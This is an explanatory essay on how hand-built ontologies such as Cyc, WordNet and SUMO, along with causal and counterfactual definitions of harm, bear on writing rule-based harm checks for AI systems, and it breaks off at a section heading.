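# What hand-built commonsense, medical and legal ontologies teach about specifying harm

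## What a hand-built ontology is, and why harm is hard to define in one

In computer science, an ontology is an explicit, machine-readable account of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. People write some ontologies by hand, statement by statement, so that a program can draw conclusions from them. Since the 1980s, large projects have done this for everyday life, medicine and law, and many of the concepts they had to define concern harm, such as injury, poisoning, adverse event and damage. This work has a new use now that engineers put rule-based checks around learned models, such as language models, whose behaviour comes from training and not from hand-written rules. A check that blocks harmful actions needs some statement of what counts as harmful.

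Explicit statements are attractive because people can inspect them. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) argue that a program reasoning from curated knowledge can show every step of its argument and where each piece of knowledge came from. (Lenat founded Cyc, a long-running ontology of common sense.) They want a trustworthy program to follow a core of ethical principles, including one against causing emotional or physical harm. They add that such principles are nuanced and conflict with one another. One of their examples, a doctor snapping a dislocated shoulder back into place, is small enough to build an ontology around. The doctor deliberately hurts the patient, but hardly anyone would call it harming the patient.

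### A small ontology, step by step

A class is a kind of thing, such as Injury or Joint. An is-a link places one class inside another: Shoulder is-a Joint, so whatever holds of every joint holds of every shoulder. A relation connects members of classes, as when an injury has a location in some part of the body. An axiom is a statement in the ontology from which a program may draw conclusions. Here are three, first in English and then in the usual notation:

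- Every shoulder is a joint: `Shoulder ⊑ Joint`
- Every shoulder dislocation is an injury located in some shoulder: `ShoulderDislocation ⊑ Injury ⊓ ∃locatedIn.Shoulder`
- A joint injury is, by definition, an injury located in some joint: `JointInjury ≡ Injury ⊓ ∃locatedIn.Joint`

A reasoner is a program that derives what follows from a set of axioms. It can work out that a shoulder dislocation is a joint injury without anyone having written that down, because the dislocation is an injury located in a shoulder, a shoulder is a joint, and a joint injury is defined as an injury located in a joint. The result is trivial with three axioms, but with several hundred thousand, no editor could trace all such consequences by hand.

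The notation belongs to description logic, a family of restricted logics in which a program can work out which classes fall under which. These logics describe things using concepts (classes) and roles (relations between two things). *Complexity Results and Practical Algorithms for Logics in Knowledge Representation* nests them to define, for example, the class of fathers who have a daughter whose children are all rich. OWL 2, a standard language for ontologies, is based on one of these logics, as *An Introduction to Symbolic Artificial Intelligence Applied to Multimedia* (2019) explains. Restricting the logic makes inference faster. Lenat and Marcus write that inference is much too slow in a logic rich enough for anything people can express in English, so most symbolic systems use a less expressive but faster one.

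Suppose the ontology also has a rule that whoever causes a person pain harms that person. Putting a dislocated shoulder back causes pain, so the reasoner concludes that the doctor harms the patient. An axiom in an ordinary description logic holds without exception. The author can rewrite it to exclude medical treatment, and again for each further exception, or can use a default rule, which holds unless something more specific overrides it. "Causing pain is harming" becomes the default. "Treating an injury is not harming" overrides it, and "treating a patient who has refused treatment is harming" overrides that in turn. Lenat and Marcus hold that almost everything people know is true only by default. They note that even the rule that each person has an older biological mother must fail somewhere, or there would already have been an infinite number of people. The drawback is that one more true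 fact can overturn a conclusion that rests on defaults, whereas adding an axiom to a strict ontology can only add conclusions.

### What a reasoner can check

An ontology is consistent if its axioms do not contradict one another, and correct if they are true. Its coverage is the share of relevant cases that it has the concepts and rules to handle. Of these three properties, a reasoner tests only consistency.

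The reasoner is good at finding contradictions, within limits. If editors declare that nothing is both a procedure and a body structure, and someone then files a new class under both, the reasoner will report that the class cannot have any members. *Using the Abstraction Network in Complement to Description Logics for Quality Assurance* (Wei and Bodenreider, 2010) gives this example, but notes that the description logic behind SNOMED CT, a very large clinical terminology, could not state that two classes exclude each other, so its reasoner could not have found this mistake.

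A reasoner cannot check whether an ontology is true, for the simpler reason that it works only on symbols. If we replace "Injury" with "K47" throughout the small ontology above, every derivation still goes through, so no derivation can depend on what injuries are like. The reasoner would find no more contradiction in an ontology where no procedure ever hurts anybody than in one where every procedure does.

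Wei and Bodenreider traced an undetected error in the July 2009 release of SNOMED CT, which had more than 289,000 active concepts. Amputation is a kind of excision, so "specimen obtained by amputation" should have been placed under "surgical excision sample", but the two were listed side by side. The reasoner didn't detect the error because the link between the two procedures, amputation and excision, was also missing, which left the two omissions consistent with each other. A human expert found the problem while reviewing a small group of similar concepts. When Wei and Bodenreider added the link between the procedures to their own copy, the reasoner derived the link between the specimens.

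Gaps in coverage are even harder to notice. The three shoulder axioms are consistent and true, but they imply nothing about burns. Lenat and Marcus distinguish being unable to conclude something from being able to conclude that it is false. The difference matters for a safety check because a program that cannot derive "this act harms someone" has not derived that the act is harmless. If the program allows whatever it has no rule against, it treats the missing conclusion as proof that the act is harmless.

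### Harm needs a comparison

Injury is easy to represent in a structure like this because an injury is a condition of a body and has a location. Harm is harder because it relates at least three things: an event, a victim, and a baseline against which the victim is worse off. Roles in description logic link only two things at a time, so a standard workaround is to treat each harm as an object and link it separately to its cause, its victim and its baseline. But this only records a judgment that someone has already made. The baseline is usually something that did not happen, and a program cannot work out what would have happened otherwise from axioms about what kinds of things exist.

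A definition of harm also has to account for consent, since a surgeon's incision and a stabbing may leave the same wound. It has to account for risk as well, because prescribers must decide before anyone knows which patients will react badly to a drug. The word "harm" also has open texture, which means that no definition settles how it applies to cases nobody foresaw.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, quote the philosopher Ben Bradley, who called the notion "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with better-behaved ones. The most widely accepted account is counterfactual: an act harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had nobody performed it. On this account, a doctor who painfully resets a dislocated shoulder does no harm, because without the doctor the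 patient's shoulder would still be dislocated.

Other cases are a problem for the counterfactual account. In one of Bradley's, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body and would have killed him anyway. He would have been no better off without the heart attack, so on the counterfactual account it did not harm him. Cases like this, in which one cause of harm acts before another can, are called pre-emption cases. The account can also count something as harm when it isn't. Suppose Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him by keeping them.

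### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the counterfactual account into something a program can calculate. Their tool is a structural causal model: a list of variables with an equation for each, fixing its value from its causes and from background factors that nobody observes. With such a model one can take a single patient, background factors included, and work out the result twice, once with the act that was chosen and once with a default act in its place. The harm is the expected shortfall:

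$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

Here *a* is the act, *x* the circumstances, *y* the actual outcome, *ā* the default act, *y\** an outcome the default act might have produced, and *U* a number for how well off the person is. Taking the maximum with zero keeps only the cases in which the person would have been better off under the default act. The opposite cases go into a separate sum for benefit.

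Their leading example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the other 40 percent. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. To model this, Richens and colleagues give each patient three independent hidden traits. A patient has a 0.5 probability of being robust enough to recover untreated, a 0.4 probability of being resistant to Treatment 1, and a 0.2 probability of being allergic to Treatment 2. A patient on Treatment 1 dies only if he is both resistant and not robust, which has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A patient on Treatment 2 dies only if he is allergic, which also has probability 0.2, so 80 percent of patients survive under either treatment.

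Next, we compare each death with what would have happened without treatment. Everyone who dies on Treatment 1 lacks robustness and would have died untreated, so the harm is zero. Treatment 2 kills allergic patients, and those who are also robust would have lived untreated, so it harms 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 of all patients. But it also saves 40 percent of all patients, compared with 30 percent for Treatment 1, so both treatments raise the survival rate by 30 points.

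Survival rates cannot distinguish the two treatments, however large the trial. Richens and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective calculated from acts and outcomes alone, including one learned from human feedback, will favour needlessly harmful acts after some change in how acts lead to outcomes. They propose subtracting a multiple of the expected harm from the utility. They tried this on a dose-response model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, fitted to trial data, and found a dose that cut expected harm by 90 percent while reducing the treatment effect by only 2 percent.

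### The causal definition

Beckers and colleagues start from causation instead. On their definition, an act harms a person if the outcome is worse than a default level of well-being and the act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. Their test for causation allows other facts to stay as they actually were. In the Batman case, the cannonball did not kill him because he was already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. Going without the golf clubs does not harm Robin, because he had no claim to them. His default is therefore to have no clubs, and he is no worse off than that. If he were Batman's caddy and had received a new set every season, the default would include the clubs, and going without them would count as harm.

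The causal definition gives different numbers for the two treatments. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) takes being cured as the default and compares each treatment with every alternative at once. Treatment 2 kills before the disease can, so it causes all the deaths that follow it and harms 20 percent of patients. Of the 20 percent who die on Treatment 1, four-fifths would have survived on Treatment 2, so Treatment 1 harms 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 percent of patients.

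| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Patients harmed, by Richens and colleagues | 0% | 10% |
| Patients harmed, by Beckers and colleagues | 16% | 20% |

Both teams accept the same probabilities and rank Treatment 2 as the more harmful. Much of the gap comes from the baseline. Beckers and colleagues object that if "no treatment" is the default, a hospital that treats nobody does no harm, and anyone trying to avoid harm would withhold Treatment 2 even when nothing else is available. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, that medicine ordinarily measures a drug's harms against a placebo, and that other questions call for other baselines. If guidelines require Treatment 1 and a doctor gives nothing, the comparison should be with Treatment 1, which gives the omission a harm above zero.

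Each side also raises a case that is awkward for the other. To handle pre-emption, Richens and colleagues use a second version of their measure, which follows an act's effects along only some causal paths. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the modeller pick the paths that give the desired answer. Richens and colleagues, for their part, describe an officer who does not swim out to a drowning soldier, whom an enemy sharpshooter then kills. Had the officer tried a rescue, a different sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. The causal definition allows us to hold fixed that this other sharpshooter never fired, in which case the rescue would have worked. It therefore implies that the officer harmed a man whom nothing could have saved. That seems wrong, yet holding facts fixed is also how the definition gets the Batman case right. Neither definition has replaced the other, and *The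 Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses both to analyse AI agents.

Risk makes the choice of default matter more. Beckers and colleagues imagine a patient whose medication keeps them stable but not fully healthy, and an operation that would either cure or kill them. If the default is full health, the medication counts as a harm, and surgery is preferable whenever the chance of death is below one half. For a patient long used to the medication, the level of well-being it provides is a reasonable default. The medication then does no harm, and no risk from surgery is acceptable.

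### Can anyone measure it?

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object to the counterfactual measure for a different reason. A patient either takes a drug or does not, so nobody can observe both outcomes in the same person. A randomised trial shows how many patients recover in each group, but not which patients would have recovered with or without the drug. Without further assumptions, the data give only a range for the share of patients harmed.

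They also show that the measure can rank treatments in a circle. In their invented tuberculosis example, one-sixth of untreated patients die and the rest keep a latent infection. Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave half with extensively resistant disease. Weak antibiotics cure one-sixth without side effects and leave five-sixths with a less resistant form. At least half the patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A clinic that switched whenever at least as many patients gained as lost would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, even though weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment.

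Sawant and Stensrud prefer to call a treatment harmful when its expected utility is lower than that of the standard of care. Trials can provide estimates of expected utility, and ranking treatments by it never produces a cycle. But the two treatments in Richens and colleagues' example are then equal again, because expected utility averages the deaths from an allergy with all the other outcomes. That may be acceptable for a regulator comparing drugs, but it fits poorly with the doctor's principle of doing no harm, which concerns deaths the doctor causes.

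### The shoulder again

Beckers and colleagues discuss a case similar to the shoulder case. Betty is drowning, and Veronica pulls her out by the arm and breaks it. If the model contains only two options, pulling her out this way or leaving her to drown, the rescue does no harm. If the model also includes a rescue that spares the arm, the answer depends on the default. The rescue harms Betty if the default is that she is safe and uninjured, but not if the default is that she drowns. Likewise, the doctor does no harm if the default is leaving the shoulder joint as it is. But if the model includes the same manoeuvre under sedation, and that is the default, the doctor who skipped the sedative has harmed the patient.

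Consent has no separate place in any of these definitions. Resetting a dislocated shoulder can have the same physical result whether or not the patient refused, so a modeller who wants the refusal to count has to write it into the utilities or the default. An ontology could record everything else about the case, including the injury, the procedure, the pain and the refusal, but someone has to use judgement to choose the baseline. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing it and expect reasonable people to disagree. Richens and colleagues likewise leave the choice of default act to whoever is asking the question.

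## Cyc: millions of default rules about everyday life

When people judge whether a doctor harmed a patient, they rely on many unstated facts, such as that patients usually want to get better and that bones do not mend overnight. Cyc is the largest attempt to write such facts down by hand. Doug Lenat started it in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. MCC spun it off as a company, Cycorp, in 1995.

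Lenat was reacting to the expert systems of the time, which held only specialists' rules. *Birth of a Thinking Machine* (Hiltzik, 2001) describes how such a program might diagnose human diseases well but answer "measles" when asked what ailed a rusting car. Lenat wanted to supply the knowledge that writers assume their readers already have. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples: nobody eats while asleep; other people's noses are normally visible and their hearts are not; half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

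Lenat thought programs could not learn commonsense facts from text because understanding text already requires them. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators, though the grammar is the same. The plan was therefore to enter a million axioms by hand so that, from the mid-1990s, programs could learn the rest by reading.

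### From a sentence to an axiom

Cycorp's editors, many of them philosophers, looked for missing knowledge in ordinary text. Lenat and Marcus give the example of a horse led into a barn "while its head was still wet". The head must be the horse's because barns have no heads, while a wet roof would have to be the barn's. An editor who noticed this would write down that horses have heads and barns have roofs, then generalise each fact as far as it stayed true by default, for example from "horses have heads" to "animals have heads". Software suggested broader classes and flagged existing statements that seemed to contradict the new one.

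The editors write in a formal language called CycL. Cyc began with a simpler notation, similar to today's knowledge graphs, but that notation was awkward for expressing relations among three things ("Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio"), beliefs and wishes, and statements about other statements. CycL can express all of these. An editor can state directly that an event left a victim worse off than some baseline, or that a patient believed the treatment was safe. Both are difficult to state in a description logic.

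Lenat and Marcus work through one inference in detail. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The reasoner has six rules to work with:

- People love their children.
- A person's daughter is one of their children.
- Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
- Anyone who sees an event knows who is acting and what they are doing.
- Finding out that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
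- When something makes you happy, you smile.

In logical notation the first rule reads

$$\forall x\,\forall y\;\big(\text{isa}(x,\text{Person})\wedge\text{parent}(x,y)\big)\Rightarrow\text{loves}(x,y)$$

or, in words, every person loves anyone whose parent they are. The reasoner assumes that the person is not smiling and combines statements two at a time until it reaches a contradiction. Since it takes the rules as given, it rejects the assumption and concludes that the person is smiling. The list of steps then serves as the answer to "why?".

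Every step is logically valid, but some parents do not love their children, so Lenat and Marcus call the result a strong argument rather than a proof.

### Contexts and competing arguments

Default rules often clash. Cyc keeps many of them apart by placing each statement in one or more contexts, which Cycorp calls microtheories. The statements in a context share assumptions, for instance that there is enough light and that the people involved can see. In the context of total darkness, nobody can see anyone's nose, and in that of heart surgery, people can see a heart. Vampires exist in some fictional contexts but not in the real world. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts.

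Cycorp's *Upper CYC Ontology flat file* (1997), which lists the project's most general concepts, also treats a law or legal code as a separate context. Cyc can therefore store the rules of two countries that forbid different things without contradicting itself.

When statements within a context conflict, Cyc collects arguments for and against each possible answer and applies further rules to choose among them. For example, Fred is a Spaniard living in Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but most people in Vitoria speak Basque. Cyc follows the more specific argument and concludes that Fred speaks Basque. In an early version, each statement had a numerical degree of certainty. Lenat writes that the team dropped these numbers because nobody knew the true values, and because the scheme became unmanageable once dozens of people were inventing them for hundreds of thousands of rules.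 Editors now state that one assertion is less likely than another, and use numbers only where they have statistics.

Preferring the more specific rule works well for languages but less well for safety. "Workers at this plant may enter the tank without a mask" is more specific than "people should not breathe toxic gas", but it should not override it. To prevent this, an editor has to add a rule about which kinds of rule may override which.

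### Over 1,100 reasoners

Reasoning in so expressive a language is slow, so Cyc separates what it represents from how it reasons. Each statement exists in CycL, but the system may also store it in other forms that suit particular reasoners. Cyc had 20 of these specialised reasoners in 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. One handles relations that form chains, such as location. It works out all the chains in advance, so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way instead of searching through dozens of links. Another solves quadratic equations, and another balances chemical equations. When a question comes in, the most efficient reasoner that can make progress takes a step, and this repeats until Cyc has an answer or runs out of time.

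Cyc's last resort was a general theorem prover that could in principle work on anything in CycL. Lenat writes in a footnote to the 2023 paper that, over decades, more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. The team had quietly switched it off about ten years before the paper, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

This was a sensible engineering decision, but it means that Cyc can fail to reach a conclusion that its own rules imply. Given enough time, a reasoner for most description logics will always determine whether one class falls under another, but Cyc has no such guarantee. According to *Evaluating CYC* (Davis, 2016), Cyc can fail even when it has the necessary knowledge, because its inference techniques may be too weak, the computation may take too long, or it may select an invalid answer. So if Cyc finds no argument that an act would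 hurt anyone, a safety check should treat the question as unanswered.

### Damage, injury and destruction

The 1997 vocabulary contains several classes that a rule about harm might use.

| Class | Meaning | Broader class |
|---|---|---|
| `IncurringDamage` | A person or some property suffers damage | Physical events |
| `IncurringAnInjury` | An animal becomes injured | `IncurringDamage` |
| `DegenerationEvent` | An object loses its function by deteriorating or breaking down | `IncurringDamage` |
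| `DestructionEvent` | At least one thing ceases to exist | Events of creation or destruction |
| `DisasterEvent` | A large group is at very high risk of injury or property damage, or suffers a lot of it | `DestructionEvent` |
| `HostileSocialAction` | A hostile event, adverse to someone, in which at least one party acts deliberately | Purposeful actions |

None of these classes means harm. `IncurringDamage` comes closest, but it covers only physical events, so it excludes losing one's savings or reputation. It also covers both a surgeon's incision and a stabbing, because its definition doesn't mention consent or a baseline. Eating a meal is a `DestructionEvent` because the food ceases to exist. A dispute is a `HostileSocialAction`, even if the parties settle it by reasoning together.

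Some of the most useful warnings are in English comments, which the reasoners cannot use. According to Cycorp's comment on `FullUseRights`, the attribute of something its owner may use without restriction, having such rights over your car does not allow you to kill people with it or blow it up in a parking lot. The reasoners could enforce this limit only if an editor rewrote it as axioms.

Later versions of Cyc had more detail. ConceptNet, a public network of everyday knowledge, includes terms from the 2012 release of OpenCyc, a free public portion of Cyc. ConceptNet's *Types of incurring damage* includes plane crashes, torture, holding hostages and deterioration, but also the activation of G proteins, a normal step in how cells respond to hormones and other signals. A program that blocked everything in this class would count a healthy body's normal processes as damage. ConceptNet's *en getting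 hurt (n)* includes stubbing and spraining as well as maiming and "malicious wounding", so it mixes accidents with attacks. ConceptNet's *en physical destruction event* includes composting as well as battles and disasters.

### Killing is worse than lying

Lenat did think about how a machine should choose between harms. He told Hiltzik that HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills crew members because it was ordered both not to lie to the crew and to lie to them about the mission. "No one ever told HAL that killing is worse than lying," Lenat said, but Cycorp had included this in Cyc.

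This ranking settles the choice if a program has exactly two options, has already identified one as a killing and the other as a lie, and has nothing else to consider. It would have ruled out HAL's solution, but it would not have settled whether HAL should deceive the crew, because the two orders would still conflict.

The ranking also does not cover risk. A doctor could avoid a tiny chance of a fatal shock by lying to a patient about a diagnosis. If avoiding a death always takes priority over avoiding a lie, the doctor must lie to every patient with a weak heart. If it only sometimes takes priority, the program needs a rule for how likely a death must be before it justifies a lie of a given seriousness. A ranking without numbers cannot provide that rule, and there are no statistics on how bad a lie is.

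Finally, someone has to decide what counts as killing, such as whether it includes switching off a ventilator at the patient's request or failing to send help. Lenat also asked whether anyone would want a robot in the house that did not understand the relative value of a moth and a baby. Swatting a moth is killing, but few people would consider it worse than lying. The ranking therefore gives acceptable answers only if victims are ranked too.

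In their 2023 paper, Lenat and Marcus expect that people will never fully agree on a core set of principles. Under their "explicitly ethical" requirement, they would therefore spread ethics over many contexts instead of relying on a single ranking. Each context would inherit the principles of a more general one and add its own revisions. Even the rule to keep promises would have exceptions, for instance when a life is in danger. One of the very few fixed requirements is that everyone the program affects can inspect its current ethical rules.

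Inspecting the rules would let people see what they disagree about. But someone would still have to decide which context applies to a given conversation, and revising a rule in a narrow context could weaken the general rule against harm. Lenat and Marcus write that Cyc has engineering solutions for all sixteen of their requirements, but they give no example of it resolving an ethical conflict.

### Plausible rules, false conclusions

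*Validation of Intelligence in Large Rule-Based Systems with Common Sense* (Jarrold, 2001) describes how Cycorp tested its own knowledge base. The company's roughly 80 employees together made an average of 1,900 changes a day. Every night, software re-ran questions that Cyc had previously answered correctly. If a test failed, a tool replayed the previous day's changes to find the one responsible. One of the questions was whether human adults can run. That test's label includes the name Pratt, and Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, had once asked Cyc "Can people run?" on a visit. Hiltzik reports that the program seemed to get tied up searching its own database.

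These tests could catch only the mistakes someone had thought to test for. To find others, Jarrold gave Cyc very open questions and read what came back. One asked whether anyone feels any emotion, to any degree, about anything. Most of the hundreds of answers were right, for example that Abraham Lincoln felt fear at his assassination. But Cyc also concluded that Hillary Clinton felt no dislike whatsoever towards Bill Clinton, and this was in the years after his affair with Monica Lewinsky had become public. The reasoning went as follows:

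1. Bill Clinton is Hillary Clinton's spouse.
2. Spouses love each other.
3. Love and dislike are contrary emotions.
4. If someone feels an emotion towards a person, they feel none of the contrary emotion towards that person.

Each statement looks roughly correct on its own. Jarrold suggests two repairs. Editors could add an exception for infidelity to the rule about spouses and record the affair, but this helps only with marriages whose troubles someone has recorded. Or they could split love into a passing feeling, which can't coexist with dislike, and a lasting attachment, which can. They would then have to revisit the other rules that mention love, such as the one used in the example of the smiling parent.

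Another deduction was that Vienna is wet, because the Danube touches Vienna, the Danube is a liquid, and anything a liquid touches is wet. The editors fixed this by inventing an attribute, "partially wet".

Rules about harm can combine in the same way. "Breaking part of a thing damages it" and "damaging someone's property harms them" both sound sensible. Together they imply that a locksmith harms a homeowner by drilling out a jammed lock at the homeowner's request.

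In a larger run, Jarrold had Cyc answer open questions about 634 arbitrarily chosen predicates (properties and relations). It made 6,229 deductions in eight and a half hours. Jarrold estimated that for every deduction that violated common sense, between 10 and 1,000 did not, which would mean about 6 to 570 such violations in total. The estimate comes from an informal check by one person, and Jarrold called for more rigorous measurement.

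Even the best rate in that range would be a problem at scale. Lenat and Marcus write that Cyc could generate tens of billions of new conclusions in a single step of reasoning. If one in a thousand went against common sense, that would be tens of millions of bad conclusions. Long arguments make this worse. Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps, and if each step independently had a 99 percent chance of being true, all hundred would be true only 37 percent of the time.

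### Vague requirements

Jarrold argues that a commonsense system cannot be formally verified. Proving a program correct requires a complete and precise specification of what it should do, but common sense has to work with vague and ambiguous statements, so the requirements must be vague too. Told that Fred loves France, a program should conclude that Fred would probably enjoy French food and a visit to France, without first asking whether "France" means the land, the culture or the people. In other cases the right answer depends on picking one of these meanings. A program should also be able to explain why a bald man bought medicine for his baldness, although nobody can say exactly how little hair makes a person bald. On this argument, testing should look more like a psychological test, in which examiners judge ability from a sample of behaviour.

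The argument applies to harm at least as well as to baldness, but it does not rule out proving precise properties of a system that also handles vague concepts. Some of Jarrold's tests check such properties. For instance, every brother in Cyc is a sibling, so the kinds of thing that can have a brother must be no broader than the kinds that can have a sibling. Similarly, a program could prove that a prescription stays below a fixed dose, even if nobody can define an overdose for every possible patient. That proof would not show that the fixed dose is safe.

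Testing by sample can easily miss rare failures. If a program passes 300 randomly chosen tests without a mistake, we can be 95 percent confident only that it fails in fewer than about 1 percent of cases, and even that assumes the sample represents the cases the program will handle.

### Precision and coverage

According to Davis, no such sample exists for common sense, and nobody knows how to build one. Davis separates Cyc's precision (the share of its statements that are true) from its coverage. Since people wrote the statements by hand, precision is presumably close to 1. This is compatible with Jarrold's errors, because false conclusions can follow from statements that each look right. Where precision falls short, Davis suspects that editors may have used the same symbol in slightly different senses, so that one statement is true in one sense and a second statement is true in another.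 "Love" in the Clinton example seems to be such a symbol.

The larger question is how much Cyc covers, and outsiders have had little evidence for judging it. Davis found Cyc hard to inspect without Cycorp's help and called the number of published examples "astonishingly small".

In 1995, Lenat reported that Cyc contained about a million axioms, after roughly a hundred person-years of work. By 2001, according to Hiltzik, it had more than 1.4 million assertions and had taken 500 person-years and $50 million. Liu's 2025 critical history, *Cyc*, gives the fullest recent figures: about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million.

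These figures do not measure coverage, as Lenat pointed out. One good rule can replace a huge number of facts. Cyc's editors wanted it to infer that no moose is a mouse, and to do the same for every other pair of animal or plant types. Stating this pair by pair for the 10,000 most common types would have taken around a hundred million statements. Instead, they linked Cyc to the standard biological classification and added one rule, that two groups do not overlap unless one lies inside the other. A knowledge base can also grow by millions of facts without gaining any on a particular subject. The last OpenCyc release held just over two million facts, but most of them only placed things in classes.

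CycIC, a set of questions generated from Cyc to test the common sense of other AI systems, also shows some of what Cyc contains. Davis (2020), in *Question templates in the CycIC training set*, sorted the questions by the template behind them. In 247 of them, someone drops or throws an object off a roof, and the question is whether the object would likely be damaged when it hits the concrete. The answer is yes for a monitor and no for a blanket. Most of these questions also mention a second object as a distraction, but Davis thought that even the language models of 2020 would have no trouble ignoring it.

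These questions test knowledge of which things are fragile, which is only a small part of harm. Damaging the monitor harmed nobody if it was rubbish that its owner wanted to destroy, and a blanket might harm someone by knocking them off a bicycle. In another 136 questions, the system must identify who "did something affecting" a person. Eating, intimidating and extraditing someone all count as affecting them, and commending them might too, so the answer doesn't show whether the person ended up worse off.

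Davis also judged 13 questions about car inspections to be wrong about which faults make a car fail. Davis's overall impression was of a huge taxonomy with "a random collection of inference techniques". That may be a little harsh on Cyc, since questions generated from templates can show the limits of the templates as well as the knowledge base.

### Was Cyc a failure?

Liu concludes that Cyc failed. It was originally meant to reach a point where it could learn by itself, but it never did, despite Lenat's repeated predictions that it would. Liu also finds no evidence that common sense gave Cycorp a commercial advantage, because all known applications use standard methods from expert systems, database integration and information retrieval. Outside researchers found Cyc hard to use, and it never competed on public benchmarks. Davis reported in 2016 that most of the AI community, including many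 who work on knowledge representation, already saw Cyc as an elaborate failure.

Cyc did well in at least one demanding comparison. In July 1998 the Pentagon gave the teams behind Cyc and a dozen other AI systems 300 pages of data to encode, and then asked complicated strategic questions. Cyc scored better than all the others combined, though Hiltzik notes that this result comes from Cycorp. Customers had also kept paying for three decades. Davis takes this to suggest that they were reasonably satisfied, though it is hard to say with what.

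MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) describes two of Cyc's medical applications, both projects with the Cleveland Clinic. In one, doctors find candidates for clinical studies by typing a request, such as for patients with bacteria after a particular heart operation. The system is meant to give its reasons for selecting each patient. In the other, Cyc looked for causal explanations of statistical links between mutations and diseases. One explanation led in about ten steps from a mutation to early osteoporosis. One step was a predicted slight rise in the patient's active vitamin D, which researchers could check against the records.

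Both verdicts seem largely right, because they concern different goals. Hand-written knowledge was useful where the subject was narrow, the data already had labels, and an expert could check the reasoning. There is only weak evidence that it ever produced general common sense, which a rule against harming people in everyday life would need. The original goal still has supporters, and in 2025 a group of AI researchers called for a new shared knowledge resource.

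### Combining Cyc with language models

Lenat and Marcus concede that Cyc is often too narrow, too slow and too poor at understanding ordinary language. They propose combining it with language models, which have the opposite strengths. Cyc could flag a model's false statements, generate millions of obvious truths for training models, infer more from a conversation, and supply sources for each step of an argument. Language models could speed up the writing of new rules by translating English into CycL.

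Each system could also check the other. A statement from a language model is suspect if no logical argument supports it, and a conclusion from Cyc is suspect if hardly anything like it appears in human writing. The second check might well have caught the conclusion about the Clintons. It works less well in unusual situations, since a correct warning about a new danger may also resemble nothing anyone has written.

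Both checks depend on translating between English and CycL. Lenat and Marcus report asking GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to translate a question that began "Did you touch a blue object" and specified the French capital and a date in 2022. The result looked nearly right, but it used several relations incorrectly, made the date the thing that touched the object, and left out "you". Language models have since become far better at writing in formal languages. But a well-formed translation can still name the wrong person, and Cyc would then reason correctly from a false account of what happened.

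## WordNet and SUMO: harm as words and as axioms

Cyc's editors tried to write down facts about the world, while WordNet covers only English words and how their meanings relate. A team led by the psychologist George Miller began it at Princeton University in the mid-1980s. It is free, large and arranges meanings in a hierarchy, so engineers have often used it as a ready-made ontology. SUMO, the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology, is an ontology in the stricter sense because its classes have axioms. Its developers mapped those classes to WordNet's meanings.

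### Synsets, glosses and hypernyms

The basic unit of WordNet is the synset, a set of words that share a meaning. "Damage", "harm", "hurt" and "scathe" form one synset. Each synset has a gloss (a short definition) and links to other synsets. The most important link is to a hypernym, a synset with a broader meaning. "Table", for example, is the hypernym of "coffee table". A word with several meanings, called senses, belongs to several synsets.

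WordNet 3.0 has 117,659 synsets and 155,287 distinct words and phrases, according to openSUSE's *wnstats*. Its current successor is Open English WordNet, an open-source project that has released an edition every year since 2019, most recently on 31 December 2025, according to its *Downloads* page. It now has 120,564 synsets, about as many as WordNet 3.0.

### Four senses of "harm"

The 2024 edition of Open English Wordnet (2024) has three senses of "harm" as a noun and one as a verb.

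| Sense | Synonyms | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Noun: an act | damage, hurt, scathe | Damaging something or someone |
| Noun: an event | damage, impairment | A change for the worse |
| Noun: a state | injury, hurt, trauma | Physical damage to the body |
| Verb | none | To cause or do harm to |

The glosses are partly circular. They define the verb "harm" as doing harm, and the noun, in the sense of an act, as damaging. A reader who already knows one of the words can follow this, but a program learns only that the words are related.

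The event sense is the most informative because it compares the victim's condition before and after the event. The counterfactual account of harm instead compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. If a doctor withholds a cure from a patient whose illness is stable, the patient gets no worse but would have been better off with the cure, so only the counterfactual account counts this as harm.

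WordNet treats harming as a kind of bodily injury. The hypernym of the verb "harm" is "injure, wound", with the gloss "cause injuries or bodily harm to". Most people would say the reverse, that injuring someone is one way of harming them. DanNet, a Danish wordnet that also displays the English links, shows only one verb below "harm", which is "sicken". A program that looked up every kind of harming would therefore find "sicken" but not stabbing, shooting or torture.

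### What the "injure" branch misses

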